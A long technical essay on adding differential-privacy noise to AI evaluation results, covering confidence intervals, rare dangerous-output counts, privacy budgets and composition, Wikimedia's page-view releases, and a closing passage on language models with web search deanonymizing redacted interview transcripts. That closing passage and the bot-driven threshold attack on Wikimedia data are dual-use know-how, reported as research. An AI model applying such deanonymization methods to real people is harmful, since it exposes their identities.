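| 500 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 2.25 | 2.8 |

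For such a model, the noise is larger than the sampling error when the test has fewer than 8/ε² items, which is 8 items at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1.

Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, found the same pattern in medical data for relative risk, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. Noise at ε = 1 widened the confidence interval from 0.264 to 0.273 in an aspirin trial with about 22,000 people and 293 heart attacks, and from 0.46 to 0.67 in a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients. At ε = 0.5, the average width in the tuberculosis trial was 141, because the noise sometimes pushed a small count close to its limit. An injury researcher with data from one squad would have counts at least as small.

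Shoham and Ligett conclude that noise does the most harm where there were already too few data to support a firm conclusion. This is reasonable near ε = 1 but not at much smaller values. A 100-item test, for example, is informative without noise but nearly useless at ε = 0.1.

Sampling error is also often larger than evaluators report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations give standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One common reason is that questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If a test of 500 items consists of 100 questions in five wordings each, and a model gets either all five wordings of a question right or all five wrong, the sampling error is 5 points, as on a test of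 100 items. That is still much larger than the 1.4 points of noise needed to protect a whole question at ε = 1.

### Small categories

Many AI tests have few items, or few in each category when the evaluator breaks down the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 items, and LiveBench, which averaged 55 per task. It also cites FrontierMath, which had about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. At ε = 1, the added noise on a 55-item task has a standard deviation of 2.6 points against a sampling error of 6.7, which is tolerable. In a category of three problems, the noise could turn a score of 33% into 80%.

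If each item belongs to a single category and the category sizes are public, publishing a score for every category uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing one, for the same reason that AIM can measure a whole table of counts with the budget needed for one cell. The evaluator still has to merge the smallest categories, but this loses little information, because a score based on three problems would be of little use to readers even without noise.

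### One interval for both errors

The simplest confidence interval puts both variances under one square root. If p* is the published noisy score, Kao and Reiter's version is

p* ± 1.96 · √(p*(1 − p*)/n + 2/(n²ε²))

In the earlier example, a model got 83 of 100 items right and the evaluator published 84.3 at ε = 1. The 95% interval accounting for the noise runs from 76.7% to 92.0%. Ignoring the noise would give 77.2% to 91.4%.

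This formula works badly on short tests, with or without noise. When a model gets all 20 items right, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the items, is no better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulations with 15 items, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions.

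Noise creates a further problem, since an interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. Nearly 90% of the simple intervals did so in Kao and Reiter's simulations with 100 items, a true rate of 10% and ε = 0.1. Putting the noisy score into the Wilson formula did not solve this. They prefer a Bayesian method, which works as follows:

1. For each possible true accuracy, calculate how likely the model was to get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n items right.
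2. Multiply each of these probabilities by the chance that the noise turned that count into the published figure, and add up the results.
3. Weight the true accuracies by these totals, treating all of them as equally plausible beforehand, and report the range that holds the middle 95%.

The method needs only the published score, n and ε, so it uses no extra privacy budget. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in most of the simulations. For a true accuracy of 50%, their average widths were:

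| ε | Width with 100 items | Width with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 points | 8 points |
| 0.3 | 27 points | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 22 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 19 points | 6 points |

Kao and Reiter assume that the publisher releases the noisy figure unchanged, even if it is negative or above 100%. Rounding such figures to the nearest possible value loses information and distorts averages. If 40 models each produced no dangerous outputs and an evaluator published every negative count as zero, noise at ε = 1 would make the published counts add up to about 20, although the true total is zero.

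### Rare failures

Suppose an institute gives a model 500 dangerous requests and counts the replies that provide real help with a weapon. The exact count is zero or one, and the institute adds Laplace noise of scale 1 before publishing it. A reader wants a rule for when the published number is cause for alarm.

| Alarm if the published count is above... | False alarms when the true count is 0 | Missed events when the true count is 1 |
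|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 2.3 | 5% | 86% |

None of these rules is acceptable for a safety decision. Even under the strictest, the model would have to produce five dangerous replies before the reader had a 95% chance of noticing.

A better kind of noise would not solve the problem, because the limits Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give on an observer's errors apply to every differentially private procedure. To keep both error rates at 5%, any procedure needs an e^ε of at least 19, which means an ε of about 2.9. Laplace noise needs an ε of 4.6. The two counts differ by one record, and the guarantee is meant to hide one record.

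How much this matters depends on the question. For estimating how often the model fails, zero failures and one failure are similar evidence even without noise. After 500 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% with no failures and about 0.95% with one (both at 95% confidence). But a single failure may be enough to show that the model can do something at all. Applying a rule such as "do not release the model if it ever gives working instructions" therefore requires the exact count.

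The institute has the exact count and can apply the rule itself, but acting on the result in public reveals it. If everybody knows that one dangerous reply blocks a release, a blocked release shows that there was at least one and an approval shows that there were none, so the noise on the published count protects very little.

Counting serious knee injuries in a squad of 25 raises the same difficulty. At ε = 1, a noisy count would not reliably show whether the squad had one such injury or none. This does little harm to a league's research, because the club doctor already knows about the injury and researchers want the rate across all clubs. If 500 players had 12 such injuries in a season, the same noise would change the total by about 1 on average. An AI evaluator cannot solve this by pooling models, because the decision is about one model.

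The two cases also differ in what needs to be hidden. A player may want the league to hide an injury, which is private information. The institute mainly wants to hide the prompt that produced a dangerous reply, but the public may need to know about the reply itself. Announcing that one of 500 prompts produced such a reply reveals almost nothing about that prompt's wording.

The institute can therefore reasonably report rare events through a restricted channel, either to the developer or to government institutes, as ISED suggests for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The recipients get the exact count and the transcript, and the public gets the noisy statistics. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the recipients to act.

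The other option is to publish the event without noise and say that the guarantee does not cover it. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) presents a standard form for describing uses of differential privacy, with a field for "unprotected quantities", meaning figures that the publisher releases without noise. An evaluator could enter "whether any reply gave working instructions" there. She should list the question even when the answer is no, because readers who know that she announces every event can infer that answer from her silence.

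For a single decisive event, it seems better to publish the exact count outside the differential privacy guarantee, provided the announcement leaves out the prompt and the method. The exact count reveals little that needs to stay secret, and adding noise could hide the most important result of the test.

### Task length, cost and tokens

Accuracy scores are easy to protect because each item can only be right or wrong, which limits how much it can change the average. Evaluators also report how long a model took, how much it cost to run and how many tokens (pieces of text) it produced. These figures have no natural upper limit, so one item could change the average by any amount, and no finite amount of Laplace noise would be enough to protect it.

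The usual solution is *clipping*, which means counting every value above a cap C as C, as with the players taller than 210 cm. One item can then move the average by at most C/n. Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens on each of 90 items and 500,000 on each of the other 10, so its true average is 68,000.

| Cap | Average after clipping | Bias | Average error from noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28,000 | −40,000 | 1,000 |
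| 200,000 | 38,000 | −30,000 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 68,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 68,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

A low cap reduces the noise but makes the model appear to use fewer tokens than it does, which can reverse a comparison. A second model that uses 40,000 tokens on every item uses fewer overall than the first, but with a cap of 100,000 it appears to use more.

Adding test items does not correct the bias from capping. With 10,000 items and the same mix of short and long runs, the average noise at the highest cap would fall to 100 tokens, but the lowest cap would still make the reported average 40,000 tokens too low. The confidence intervals above do not account for this bias, so the evaluator has to report the cap.

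She also has to choose the cap without looking at the confidential results, or use part of the privacy budget to choose it. Setting it at the largest value in the data would reveal something about the longest run. For the same reason, she cannot base the amount of noise on how much the result for this particular dataset would change if one item changed. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a method that uses a smoothed upper limit on that change, which may be safe but is more complicated.

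It is often simpler to set a token limit before the test and stop the model when it reaches that limit. The limit then causes no bias in the average, although the evaluator is now measuring performance under it. She could also publish the share of items that took more than, say, 100,000 tokens. That share is based on an ordinary count, which one item can change by at most 1.

### Comparing two models

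Readers often care less about either model's score than about which model is better. If the evaluator runs both models on the same test, comparing them item by item removes much of the error caused by differences in item difficulty.

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 380. A succeeds where B fails on 50 items, and B succeeds where A fails on 30. If a reader has only the two scores, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Miller's paired formula uses the difference on each item:

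√(Var(s_A − s_B)/n)

This gives 1.8 points, and the difference is now statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The evaluator can publish the difference between the two scores as one noisy number. The difference on each item is −1, 0 or 1, so replacing an item can change the total by up to 2. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, and the combined error is 1.9 points. If she published the two scores separately, with half the privacy budget for each, the noise in their difference would be 0.8 points. The reader also couldn't calculate the paired error and would have to use an error of about 2.7 points.

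Readers can't calculate the paired error from this release because it omits how often the models disagreed. That number is also confidential, but the evaluator can publish the 50 and the 30 as two noisy counts in a single release. Replacing one item can lower one count by 1 and raise the other by 1, so the sensitivity is still 2. The combined error on the difference rises slightly, to 1.95 points, and readers can estimate the uncertainty themselves.

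*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an approximation that doesn't require the second count. Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. In the example, this gives 0.16, and the actual value is 0.158.

Wang also found that random variation in a model's answers usually contributes more to the paired error than the choice of questions does, so running each item many times and averaging the results greatly reduces that error. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing and averaging together reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

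Privacy noise cancels part of this gain. With 164 items and ε = 1, the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about as large as the remaining statistical error of 1 to 2 points. The smallest detectable difference rises to between 4 and 5 points. The noise matters much more to an evaluator who has removed most of the other errors than to one who publishes a single run.

Comparing many models at once requires more noise, because one item can affect every model's score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to several models, but it needs every model's result on every item, so the evaluator would have to run the analysis herself and add noise to any results she published.

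### Choosing ε

Organisations that use differential privacy choose very different values of ε. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) compares 140 commercial and governmental configurations with academic research. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profit organisations, and 0.1 in academic papers. Some organisations followed regulations or common practice, some adjusted ε until the results were useful, and some chose it arbitrarily. OpenDP, an open-source project, collects examples in a public registry as a basis for debate.

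These medians are hard to use as a guide because the units of privacy differ. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by Ted, a privacy consultant and blogger, gives the unit next to each value.

| Release | ε | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity on one day |
| Apple, popular emojis | 4 | One user's activity on one day |
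| US Census Bureau, where people live and work | 8.6 | One person |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, human trafficking | 12 | One victim |

The main objection to the larger values of ε is that they guarantee very little privacy. As Ted points out in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, an observer who starts with a 10% suspicion about someone could end up more than 99% sure when ε = 7. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the related concern that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to suggest a guarantee that such values do not provide.

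Ted still defends large values of ε in some cases. The stated ε is an upper limit on how much a release leaks, and better mathematics may show that a complicated procedure leaks less. Attacks on real releases have often been less successful than the limit allows. If an organisation gives up on differential privacy, it will usually publish the data anyway, using a weaker method that sets no limit on leakage.

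These arguments do not help much with a single test score. Ted accepts that the limit is already exact for simple releases such as one table of counts, and the same is true of one count with Laplace noise. At ε = 7, the noise makes almost no difference, because rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives the true count 97% of the time.

An evaluator can choose a smaller ε by limiting both the noise and what an observer can learn. If she wants the noise to be at most a quarter of the sampling error for a model that gets half the items right, which makes the confidence interval about 3% wider, she needs an ε of at least 11.3/√n. That is 0.5 for 500 items, 1.1 for 100 items and 2.5 for 20 items. If she also wants to keep an observer who starts at even odds from becoming more than 75% sure of any one result, she needs an ε of at most ln 3, or about 1.1. She can meet both conditions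 if the test has about 106 items or more.

This calculation uses only the length of the test, so it avoids the leak that the LEMURS team risked by tuning ε on the real data. The upper limit of 1.1 has to cover everything she publishes about the same items, so if she plans to update a score or break it down further, the first release must use only part of that limit.

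## How the privacy budget adds up over repeated releases

If a test score is released with ε = 1.1, an observer who starts at even odds on one item's result can become at most 75% sure of it. Each release with the same ε can multiply her odds by up to 3, so a second release can raise them from 3:1 to 9:1, which makes her 90% sure. After four releases, she could be almost 99% sure. Küchler and colleagues use the same 75% and 90% figures for attacks on two AI models trained on one person's data.

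*Composition* is the set of rules for adding up these losses. It matters to any evaluator who tests every new model on the same hidden items.

### Simple addition

Suppose an evaluator publishes one score with a guarantee of ε₁ and another with ε₂, both based on the same items. The chance of a particular pair of scores is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Replacing one item changes the first factor by at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂), so it changes their product by at most

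e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Two releases with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, and k releases at the same ε have a combined guarantee of kε. This holds even if the first score influences what the evaluator publishes next. Any values of δ also add up.

Repeated releases are risky because a reader can average out the noise. If the evaluator published a count of 83 correct answers 100 times, each time with new Laplace noise at ε = 1, the average would be off by only about 0.1 of a question, and rounding it would almost always give exactly 83. She should therefore draw the noise once and repeat the same figure whenever somebody asks, which uses no more of the budget.

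Releasing a new model's score requires new noise and adds to the privacy loss, because one test item can affect every model's score. If 100 models all get an easy question right, replacing it with an impossible one lowers all 100 scores.

### Separate categories and repeated measures

Privacy losses do not add up when the releases use separate items, as with scores for separate categories of a test. Under this rule, known as parallel composition, the total loss is the largest single ε. If the evaluator publishes a noisy count of correct answers at ε = 1 for each of ten topics with 50 items each, readers can add the counts to get the overall score. The noise in that score has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.28 if she had published the overall score directly at the same ε.

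Privacy losses add up when several measures are published on the same items. If an evaluator publishes the accuracy, the refusal rate and the share of runs that exceeded a token limit, each at ε = 1, the total is ε = 3. The total is also 3 if she publishes tables of accuracy by topic, by language and by difficulty, each at ε = 1, because each item counts in all three tables.

Treating each model's result on each item as a separate record would keep ε at 1 for 100 models. But as with repeated runs of one item, the guarantee would not cover what the scores together reveal about the item, such as whether it is unusually easy.

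### Why the total can grow more slowly

Simple addition assumes that every release gives the observer as much evidence as the guarantee allows, and that all of it points the same way. In practice, the evidence is sometimes misleading because of the noise. In the earlier example of a count with Laplace noise at ε = 1, an output below 82 was evidence that the model got the last item wrong, but such an output would still appear about 18% of the time if the model got it right. Over many releases, some of the evidence cancels out, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of releases.

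The *advanced composition theorem* of 2010 uses this to give a better bound. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it for k releases that each satisfy pure ε-differential privacy as

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

In return, the evaluator has to accept a δ above zero. With 100 releases at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total ε is about 0.54, instead of the 1 given by simple addition. With ten releases it is 0.17, worse than the 0.1 from simple addition, so the theorem helps only when there are many releases.

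Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, point out that this theorem is not tight even for something as simple as adding Gaussian noise to several answers. Their alternative keeps track of the *privacy loss*, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with the real dataset than with its neighbour. If an item moves a score by Δ and the evaluator adds Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ, the loss is

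Δ²/(2σ²) + Δz/σ²

Because z is random, the loss follows a normal distribution. Its mean is Δ²/(2σ²), which Bun and Steinke call ρ, and its variance is Δ²/σ², or 2ρ. When the evaluator publishes several scores with independent noise, the means and variances both add up. The total loss is therefore also normal, and the sum of the ρ values describes it completely.

Their general definition, *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, extends this to other kinds of noise. A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for all neighbouring datasets x and y and every α > 1,

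D_α(M(x) ‖ M(y)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Larger values of α give more weight to outputs that are much more likely with x than with y. Gaussian noise meets this limit exactly, and any procedure with pure ε-differential privacy meets it with ρ = ε²/2.

The result can be converted back to an ordinary ε. The chance that the loss exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)). Setting this chance equal to δ gives λ = 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so the guarantee is

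ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

### A ledger for 100 scores

Suppose an evaluator has 500 hidden items, expects to publish one accuracy score for each of 100 models, and wants a total guarantee of ε = 1 for each item. One item can move a score by 0.2 percentage points. If the ε values simply add up and are split equally, each score gets ε = 0.01, and its Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2/0.01, or about 28 percentage points.

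For Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion formula gives a total ρ of about 0.0175, so each score gets 0.000175. Since ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), the noise needed is

σ = Δ/√(2ρ) = 0.2/√0.00035 ≈ 10.7 points

The table compares this with other choices. The sampling error is for a model that gets half the items right.

| Hidden items | Total ε | Noise and accounting | Noise per score | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
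| 500 | 1 | Laplace, simple addition | 28 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | Laplace, advanced theorem | 15 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | Gaussian, adding up ρ | 10.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 5 | Gaussian, adding up ρ | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | Gaussian, adding up ρ | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 500 at a time, each retired after 20 scores | 1 | Gaussian, adding up ρ | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |

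At ε = 1, better accounting removes more than half of the noise, but the remaining 10.7 points of noise would still hide most differences between competing models. Using ten times as many items helps much more, because each item has a tenth of the influence on every score.

The older method, Laplace noise with simple addition, adds less noise than the Gaussian method for up to 14 scores at ε = 1. With seven scores, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, slightly below the sampling error. An institute that tests only a few models a year could therefore use the same 500 items for about a year without losing much accuracy.

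With Gaussian noise, an observer would very rarely become as sure as a total of ε = 5 allows, which is 99.3% in the earlier table of limits. Suppose an observer knows the results on all the other items and knows that the 100 models either all solved the last item or all failed it. With 2.3 points of noise on each score, her best guess from the 100 scores would be right about 67% of the time, slightly less than the 70% for a single count with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An evaluator who accepts the protection for the single count could reasonably accept this too, but she should publish ρ or σ along with ε so that readers can see how strong the protection is.

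### Retiring items

In the last row of the table, each item contributes to only 20 scores, so each score can use a twentieth of the item's total ρ instead of a hundredth. The simplest way to do this is to write five separate 500-item tests and use each for 20 models. Models in different groups would then answer different questions, so the evaluator could no longer compare them item by item.

She can avoid a sudden break by replacing 25 items after every score. Each new item stays in the test for 20 scores, and two models tested one after the other share 95% of their items. This requires 2,975 items over the 100 scores, compared with 2,500 for the five separate tests.

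The evaluator could reduce noise more by writing all 2,500 items at the start and using them for every model than by retiring items. The noise would then be 2.1 points and the sampling error 1.0 point. But she would have to run 250,000 items instead of 50,000, and the first developer to record the prompts during a test would have the whole set. Retiring items makes more sense if she also worries about contamination, because the later items stay unused until she needs them. She can also publish the retired items if they are not hazardous, although their results would then no longer be secret.

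### Athletes leave, but test items stay

Privacy loss would add up differently in a sports league, because its data grows every season and its players eventually leave. If the league publishes one set of injury figures per season at ε = 0.2 per player, someone who plays for five seasons has a total of ε = 1, and someone who plays for fifteen has a total of ε = 3. A test item is used again in every new model's score, so its total keeps growing until the evaluator removes the item.

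The league could also leave players out of later releases once their budget is used up. Küchler and colleagues call this user rotation, in which new users replace those with no budget left. But a league that dropped players after five seasons would have little data on older athletes, whose injuries may differ from those of younger ones. An evaluator who retires an item loses less if she can write a new one of similar difficulty.

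A player's departure protects him only from releases about later seasons. A study of injuries over the past ten years uses the records of players who have since left, which adds to those players' total privacy loss. A league that keeps its old data open to new questions has much the same problem as an evaluator with a fixed test.

### Running totals

Some publishers want to update one total as new records arrive. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) give the example of a website where people checked themselves for swine flu symptoms. Health officials wanted to track the number of cases over time. Each person would use the site about once, so it was enough to hide a single visit, which the authors call *event-level* privacy. For a search engine, which people use constantly, they recommend *user-level* privacy, which hides everything one person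 does.

A league might publish a running total of injuries every day for a year. If it added new noise to each total, an injury on the first day would affect all 365 totals, so each would need a lot of noise. The league could instead add noise to each day's count and then add up the noisy counts. Each injury would then affect only one count, but the running total would contain the noise from every day so far.

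The method in the 2010 paper uses noisy subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more days. To get the total for the first seven days, the league adds the subtotals for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. Each injury falls in at most one block of each length, and each total needs only a few blocks. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) designed a similar counter independently. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise for a simple version at ε = 1.

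| Method | Noise after 365 updates | Noise after a million updates |
|---|---|---|
| New noise on every running total | 516 | 1.4 million |
| Noise on each count, then add | 27 | 1,414 |
| Noisy subtotals | At most 36 | At most 123 |

The subtotals are very useful over a million updates, but with Laplace noise they are no better than the simpler method for one season of daily figures.

These figures are for hiding one injury. If a player can have up to three injuries in a season, hiding all of them requires three times as much noise. Measurements such as training load are harder to protect because every player contributes data every day. Dwork and colleagues prove that no reasonably accurate procedure can continually update a statistic with user-level privacy if that statistic can rise by a large amount many times.

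An AI evaluator who keeps writing new tests could use a running total to publish, for example, how many of them have produced a dangerous reply so far. The method does not help with scores on a fixed test, because each new score is a new query on all the old items.

*Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) lets the protection of older records weaken slowly. This might suit athletes, whose old fitness data may matter less to rivals after a few years. It would be a poor choice for a prompt about making a weapon, which could be just as dangerous ten years later.

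### When the number of releases is unknown

The advanced composition theorem lets earlier answers influence which question comes next, but it requires the evaluator to fix the number of releases and the ε of each one in advance. But she cannot know how many models will appear, and she may want to use a larger ε to get a more accurate score for a model whose first results look alarming.

Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* stops further releases before they exceed a preset total budget. A *privacy odometer* has no fixed budget and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss. Adding up the values of ε works for both tools, but putting those values into the advanced formula does not, because the evaluator may have chosen them based on what earlier releases revealed.

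They built a filter whose total grows at the same rate as in the advanced theorem, though with larger constants. They also proved that an odometer sometimes has to give a worse bound than a filter. The odometer's bound must hold at every moment, including one an analyst chooses because the results so far happen to be unusually revealing.

*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed the extra constants from the filter. Under its rule, the evaluator adds up the ρ values so far and refuses any release that would take the total over the limit. In the 500-item ledger, the limit was 0.0175. A score with 2.2 points of noise uses about 0.0041, so she could publish four of them. The remainder would cover one last score with 4.6 points of noise.

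More exact accounting methods track the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Two teams proved independently in 2026 that these methods can fail when the evaluator chooses each release after seeing the earlier outputs. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, construct a case with two possible second releases, each of which would fit the budget if the analyst had committed to it from the start. Each is better at revealing different things, so an analyst who looks at the first output before choosing between them can learn more than the budget allows.

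Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, but show that for a budget stated as ε and δ, the true values exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly as the interaction gets longer. Evaluators can avoid the problem by adding up ρ, which remains valid. Regehr and colleagues also report that the common accounting rules hold when several parties ask questions at the same time, as several teams sharing one test set would.

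### Rules for many releases

A filter works only if someone enters every release into it. Organisations usually report each release separately, and Küchler and colleagues designed DPolicy to track them together. An administrator writes rules that each specify which releases to count, the unit of privacy and the budget. When someone wants to publish a result, the system checks it against every rule that applies and either allows or rejects it.

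DPolicy uses many rules because no single budget works well for a large organisation. One limit on everything the organisation publishes would have to be so high that it guaranteed almost no privacy, while separate limits for each release would not account for how privacy loss adds up across releases. DPolicy can set a stricter limit for sensitive types of data and a looser one for the total. It can also limit a user's privacy loss per day and per month at the same time.

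An AI evaluator could use this to separate public scores from feedback to developers. One rule might limit the public scores to ε = 1 per item, and another might limit public scores and private feedback together to ε = 5. Both rules are necessary because a developer sees the public scores as well as its own feedback. The evaluator could also set a lower limit for items about biological weapons than for items about mathematics.

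Küchler and colleagues tested DPolicy on collections of release requests and published the code. DPolicy cannot check whether a rule's assumptions are true. If an administrator labels two tests as unrelated when one contains reworded questions from the other, DPolicy will count their privacy losses separately.

### Wikimedia's daily page views

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published differentially private figures every day since 2023. They show how many people in each country viewed each page. Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023), in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*, describe how the system works:

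1. Each reader's device marks the first ten different pages it opens that day, and only those count.
2. The server counts the marked views for each page and country.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 18 views to each count.
4. It publishes only the noisy counts of 90 or more.

The unit of privacy is one user on one day, but Wikimedia does not track people across devices, so it can limit only what each device contributes. Each day's privacy budget is ρ = 0.015, which converts to an ε of about 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷ or 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

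No privacy budget covers all the days together. Adeleye and colleagues say that someone who regularly views the same page from the same country over a long period might become visible in the data. They chose a low ρ partly to give reasonable protection over longer periods, and they leave out some countries where publication could be dangerous.

Küchler and colleagues estimated the loss over a month using Bun and Steinke's rule for groups, which multiplies ρ by the square of the number of linked records. For 31 days this gives ρ = 14.4 and an ε of about 42. They note that this is only an upper bound, and it is far too high for these releases. The rule allows for a statistic that combines all 31 days, but Wikimedia counts each day separately with new noise. The daily losses therefore add up to ρ = 31 × 0.015 = 0.465, which gives an ε of about 5.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Over a year, ε reaches about 23.

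For older data, Wikimedia had only hourly totals and could not limit what one device contributed. It used Laplace noise at ε = 1 to protect 30 page views per day for most of the period from 2017 to 2023, and 300 per day for 2015 to early 2017. These choices required much more noise. A publisher who adds differential privacy later may find that the old records lack the information needed to do it well.

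The daily system has raised the median number of published figures per day from 9,000 to 360,000, and more than 95% of the recent counts were within 50% of their true value. The system has kept running, and Green (2026), in *Preliminary results of Wikipedia readership research*, found its figures for October 2025 usable for most countries.

Wikimedia's daily unit makes some sense because what a person reads each day is new information. A hidden prompt does not change from day to day, so repeated releases add to the privacy loss for the same information. An evaluator who copied the method and reported only a daily ε would leave out this accumulation, which matters most to her.

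### Exact figures alongside noisy ones

Wikimedia also publishes exact worldwide page counts, as it did long before it used differential privacy. The stated guarantee for the country figures does not cover the worldwide counts.

It also still publishes an older version of the country figures. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer and rounds the other counts up to the next hundred. The paper describes how an attacker could use such a threshold to find out which country a person is in. The attacker uses bots to view an obscure page exactly 1,000 times from every country, then emails the person a link to it. If the person opens the link, the page appears in the data for their country. Noise in the newer version does not prevent this attack while the rounded version remains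 public.

An evaluator who has already published exact scores for 20 models can't give those releases a finite ε afterwards. But adding noise to later scores still limits how much more they reveal. She should say that the guarantee covers only the new releases, or start again with new test items if she wants it to cover everything.

Repeated noisy releases are also harder to interpret. Triedman and colleagues asked 15 people with data science experience to work with Wikimedia's figures. The participants could easily use the margin of error given for a single count but struggled to calculate one for an average of several counts. An evaluator who publishes many noisy scores should therefore calculate the uncertainty of common comparisons for readers.

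### Who stops the releases

If two institutes share the 500 items and each uses the ledger's full ρ of 0.0175, the total is 0.035. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives ε = 1.4, a modest increase over the 1 that each institute reports. With five institutes, ε would be 2.3. No institute can calculate the total without knowing what the others have published, so they need a common ledger. Alternatively, they could divide the items among themselves and give up the advantage of a longer test.

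A league office could track how much of the privacy budget its clubs' releases have used and refuse any release that would exceed it. Government institutes in different countries have no comparable authority above them. They could agree to let one member track the budget, but each would then need that member's permission before publishing a score on the shared items.

Developers may compete for the privacy budget. If the budget covers 100 public scores and one company requests 80 for versions of its model, only 20 remain for everyone else. The evaluator could give each developer a fixed share, or use a method like the Ladder or Thresholdout, which gives new information about the hidden items only for some submissions.

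If a much more capable model appears after the budget is gone, a filter would block publication of its score, even though the public may need that result most. The evaluator could keep the budget from running out by using a tenth of the remaining ρ on each score. In the 500-item ledger, noise would then rise from 3.4 points for the first model's score to 9.2 for the twentieth's. The newest models, which are often the ones people worry about most, would get the least accurate scores.

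It seems better to keep a set of unused items for such cases. If she has none, she can raise the limit and announce the new total. This weakens the guarantee for the items, but the stated figure remains true. Someone outside the team that wants to publish should make this decision, since that team will nearly always have a good reason for one more score.

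## Summarising prompts and transcripts

Readers who see a score of 83% know that the model failed on 17% of the items, but not how. It may have misread the questions, given up early or cheated, and a developer or regulator would respond differently to each. The explanation is in the transcripts. An evaluator could remove the names from them and publish the rest, have a language model summarise them, or publish only noisy counts of each kind of failure.

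### Why removing names is not enough

A text's subject, style or a single rare detail can identify its author, much as a distinctive gait can identify an athlete. Removing names leaves these clues in place. Until recently, a skilled person might have needed hours to follow them, but language models with web search can do it in minutes.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out 24 scientists who had discussed published work, then had a model search the web for that work. It found the right publications for six of them, and each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist. The matches relied on methods, timelines and the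 make-up of research teams. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on people whose identities they could check. They selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. A model with web search then identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn page probably take less care to stay anonymous than most, so the success rate would be lower for other users. On the scientists' interviews, the same method identified 9 of the 33 people it tried, as far as the researchers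 could tell from their own checks.

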